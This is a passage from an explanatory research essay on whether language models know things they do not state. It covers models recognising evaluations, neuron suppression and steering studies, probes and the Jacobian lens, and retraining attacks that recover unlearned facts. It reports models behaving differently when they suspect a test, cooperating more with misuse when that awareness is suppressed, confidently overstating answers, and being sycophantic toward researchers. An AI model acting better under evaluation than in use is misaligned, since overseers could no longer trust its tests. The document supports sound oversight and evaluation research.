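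The sign therefore reflects more than a multiple-choice layout, but it mostly captures one kind of recognition. Before this training, the model sometimes remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, and sometimes that someone seemed to be checking how it would behave. The sign tends to appear on prompts that drew the first kind of remark (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those that drew the second (−0.09).

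Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared, using methods they had built on the original model. They tested ten linear probes, a method called the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of the model that have learned to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median AUROC of 0.661, 0.717 and 0.632, respectively, across four datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the results. On one dataset, all three were close to 0.5. On another, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there doesn't show that a method detected recognition.

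The direction from one of the probes predicted the sign no better than chance on real users' requests (AUROC 0.477). Yet pushing the activations along this direction towards evaluation, at six layers, raised the rate of the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing them towards deployment lowered it to 0.9%. So even if pushing along a direction changes how often the sign appears, an overseer can't infer that the direction will work as a monitor.

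### Suppressing the signal

If recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, suppressing the recognition should change the behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons responsible for models' remarks about tests. They compared each neuron's activity during sentences that mention a test with its activity during the rest of the model's reasoning. Then they took the 5,000 neurons that differed most and fixed each at the average activity it had shown outside those sentences.

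Before the intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Holding the same number of random neurons steady had little effect. Suppressing the test neurons also made QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, refuse fewer harmful requests, as we would expect if it refused partly because it recognised a test.

But these neurons might also push the model towards refusal directly. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the representation, multiplied by the neuron's activity, and that vector can have a component along a direction associated with refusal. Let r be this direction, with length 1, and let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the change

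Δ − (r · Δ)r

which suppresses the neurons without changing the layer's output along r. Remarks about tests remained rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned (48% to 57%, depending on the number of neurons).

The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease in refusals, and possibly none. Unstated awareness explained at most another 39% to 47%, because that share includes any other internal changes. Attributing the whole decrease to test awareness would therefore overstate its effect by about a factor of two.

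Similar experiments on Anthropic's models are also hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in ordinary use than in tests. It also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be just as cautious in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that inhibition again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

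It is also unclear what the suppressed representations are about. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that removing representations associated with recognising an evaluation can reveal otherwise hidden malicious tendencies. They identify these representations by words such as "fake" and "fictional". A model could treat a scenario as fiction but not as a safety test, and might behave differently for that reason.

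*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model may represent something broader still. In its experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, directions associated with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased measured test awareness about as much as directions associated with scheming. The model may be responding to what someone seems to expect, whether or not that person is testing it.

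On the permissive view, a model knows that a prompt is a test whenever the wording reveals this, but so does an untrained network. The probe results support the claim that models have usable information about whether a prompt is a test when it is in a benchmark format, but the evidence is much weaker for other prompts. Feng and colleagues' results support the claim that models use this information, but they also show that part of its apparent effect is unrelated to awareness.

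The evidence that recognising tests serves a goal is only suggestive. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3, a family of open models, remarked on tests much more often after reinforcement learning than after earlier training. The models may have learned to anticipate what evaluators reward, but the increase doesn't show that recognising tests earned them a higher reward. The content of the signal is still disputed. As for access, an overseer can learn more by asking a model than by waiting for it to mention a test, but can't yet rely on either method.

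### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) tests whether models know facts they don't state. For each question, it compares methods of ranking correct and incorrect answers. A method's score, K, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher. With one correct answer and four incorrect ones, a method that ranks the correct answer third orders two of the four pairs correctly, so K is 0.5.

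External methods rank the answers by the model's output probabilities, while the internal method ranks them using a probe on the activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is higher than its external K. They tested three models on four kinds of fact, and the internal K was higher in all 12 combinations. The average difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

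Some of this knowledge is hidden only until the question is asked in the right way, much as people can recognise a name they couldn't recall. The best external method in every combination showed the model a proposed answer and measured the probability that it called the answer true. Llama's gap was small because this method worked especially well on it.

The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it is trained on labelled answers. If most of the correct answers were famous places, for example, a probe could learn to rank famous places higher. So the gap counts as the model's knowledge only to the extent that the probe beats a similar classifier given only the text. A successful ranking by the probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

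### Content that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues approach unstated knowledge from the other direction, by looking for representations that could affect what the model says later. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in a representation would affect the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. At each layer ℓ, they average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

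J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the representation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read a representation, they multiply it by this matrix, then use the model's usual final step to turn the result into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those the representation tends to make the model say at some point.

The average matters because a representation can lead to a word in one context for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Averaging picks out representations that make a word more likely in general, even if the word never appears in the current response. Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens needs no labelled examples of the property, so it can't learn the answers from them.

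In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words for a bug in a program the model was given, and for a protein's biological function when the prompt gave only its sequence. Gurnee and colleagues also found that these representations do more than prepare the model's output. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is much better evidence that the model uses the representations than a ranking by a probe.

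A word's absence from the lens's output doesn't show that the model lacks the corresponding fact. The lens detects concepts that correspond to single tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions to longer phrases. Its output is mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it relies on an average of small changes, it could also miss a fact that affects the model's words only in unusual contexts.

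The lens and the probe could also disagree about the same fact. If a probe ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the capital of Australia but the lens shows only "Sydney", a researcher can read out the correct answer, but it is apparently not ready for the model to output. If the lens shows "Canberra" and the model still writes "Sydney", that is stronger evidence that the model knows the answer and isn't stating it.

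A model can also state more than it knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Someone who asked only whether the model knew more than it said would miss these cases.

For factual questions, the permissive view again gives a trivial result, because even an untrained network carries the information. *Inside-Out* provides good evidence that the information is usable. The Jacobian lens provides evidence that models use some unstated content, but not that they use the particular facts that the *Inside-Out* probes ranked correctly. The rankings also don't show that knowing those facts helps with any goal. The probes might track how plausible an answer sounds, as some truth probes do, so it's also uncertain whether they detect the right content. An overseer with labelled answers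 and access to the activations can learn more from the model than someone who reads only its answers.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiments are older than most of the evidence above, but they show clearly that an overseer can miss information that a model retains after unlearning. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested whether other, independent facts returned. For every unlearning method they tested, retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. The methods included RMU, training on incorrect facts, and gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the original text less probable. The result applies to information learned in the models' original training, and to unlearning that left performance on other tasks largely intact.

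Because the facts are independent, the retraining examples couldn't have supplied the missing answers. Let Y be the answers to the held-out questions, D the facts used for retraining, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The retrained model computes its answers from U(θ) and D, so by the data processing inequality

I(Y; new answers) ≤ I(Y; U(θ), D) = I(Y; U(θ) | D)

The equality holds because D alone carries no information about Y. Any recovered information about Y must therefore have been in the treated weights, and D can serve at most as a key for reading it.

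An illustration shows how misleading ordinary questions can be. Suppose each question has four equally likely options, and a model's accuracy was 70% before unlearning and 30% afterwards. If retraining recovers 88% of the original accuracy, the model will answer 61.6% of the held-out questions correctly. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, accuracy a on such questions guarantees at least

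2 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

bits of information per answer. That is 0.01 bits at 30% accuracy and 0.43 bits at 61.6%. An overseer who only asked the treated model questions would find almost none of the information that the retraining revealed.

A failed probe, like those on models treated with RMU, can't show that the model doesn't know the fact either. The model's activations may just not have encoded the fact on that prompt.

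### Recovery cost as a measure of absence

A developer could instead report how much effort it takes to get the facts back. First they specify a class of attacks, such as retraining on related facts or searching for prompts, and a way to measure the budget, such as the number of examples or the amount of computation. The recovery cost is then

C(a) = the smallest budget with which any attack in the class reaches accuracy a on held-out facts

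A successful attack shows that C(a) is no higher than the budget it used. Allowing more kinds of attack can lower C(a) but not raise it. The 2025 finding that emphasising the right keywords recovers much of the unlearned knowledge suggests that C(a) is low, because those attacks need only prompts. A developer who tested only retraining attacks could miss them.

To interpret how many examples the treated model needs to relearn the facts, we need to compare that number with how many a similar model needs if it never saw them. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his memory by how much less time he needed to relearn a list than to learn it in the first place. If the treated model needs a tenth as many examples as the other model, something useful has survived the unlearning. If both need the same number, the remaining traces give an attacker no advantage with that many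 examples.

This comparison uses examples of the facts the researcher wants to recover. Deeb and Roger's design is a stricter check, because a model that never saw the facts can't learn the held-out ones from independent examples, however many it gets. Its accuracy on them should stay near the level of guessing, so any reliable improvement beyond that level in the treated model is evidence that the facts remained.

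Stating how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge is better than claiming "the model no longer knows" because other people can check the statement and a developer can use it to make a decision. The relevant attacks use prompts if outsiders can only send prompts, but they have to include retraining if the developer publishes the weights. Failed attacks don't prove that recovery takes a lot of effort, since someone might find a better attack, but they show which attacks the model withstood and how much effort went into them.

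On the permissive view, the claim that the facts were gone is false for the models that Deeb and Roger tested. On the usable-information view, it is false if the decoder may retrain the model, but could be true if the decoder is limited to ordinary questions. On the view that knowledge requires use, the answer depends on whether we count only prompts that the model might receive or also later training. The recovered facts would help someone who wanted to misuse the model, so they count as knowledge relative to that person's goals. Retraining also recovered the right facts, since the held-out questions had specific answers that the retraining examples didn't reveal. An overseer who used only ordinary questions might wrongly conclude that unlearning had worked, but retraining a copy would show that it hadn't.

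### The verdicts and the experiments that could settle them

The table gives each view's verdict on each claim. "Untested" means that none of the experiments above tests what the claim means under that view.

| What knowledge requires | The model knows it is being tested | The model knows more facts than it states | The model no longer knows removed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the information | Supported if the prompt gives the test away, but trivial | Supported, but trivial | Rejected |
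| Usable information | Supported for benchmark formats, weak elsewhere | Supported | Rejected if the decoder may retrain the model |
| Use by the model | Partly supported | Untested for the facts that probes ranked | Depends on whether later training counts |
| Usefulness for a goal | Untested | Untested | Rejected for a misuser who can retrain |
| The right content | Disputed | Untested | Rejected |
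| Access by an overseer | Partly supported | Supported with labels and activations | Rejected if the overseer can retrain a copy |

The dispute about test awareness is mainly about what the supposed test signal represents and whether the model uses it. Researchers could write each request in both a benchmark layout and an ordinary one, and separately vary whether something else in the context shows that it is a test. They could then suppress the signal in a model that marks suspected tests. The signal probably represents testing if the marks disappear only where the context provides evidence of a test, and style if they disappear wherever the layout looks like a benchmark. Measuring refusals in the same experiment would show whether the model also uses the signal to decide how to behave, provided the researchers preserve the refusal direction, as Feng and colleagues did.

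To test whether a model uses facts that it doesn't state, researchers could choose questions that the model answers wrongly even though a probe ranks the correct answer first. They could then set tasks that require the fact without asking for it. For example, if the model names the wrong capital for a country, they could ask it to plan a visit to that country's parliament. If the model plans for the right city, and changing the representation that the probe reads makes it plan for a different one, then it uses a fact that it doesn't state. Some of the wrong answers should be common misconceptions, so that a model relying on a representation of what most people believe would fail the task.

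To test whether unlearning has removed facts, researchers could train two models on the same data, except that only one sees the facts. They would apply unlearning to that model, then run the same attacks on both with increasing budgets. If the attacks recover the facts from the treated model with a smaller budget, the claim of removal fails. If they do equally well on both models at every budget up to the largest that a realistic attacker could have, an overseer has good reason to treat the facts as gone. On the permissive view, the facts are gone only if the weights contain no trace of them, which no experiment with a limited budget can establish.
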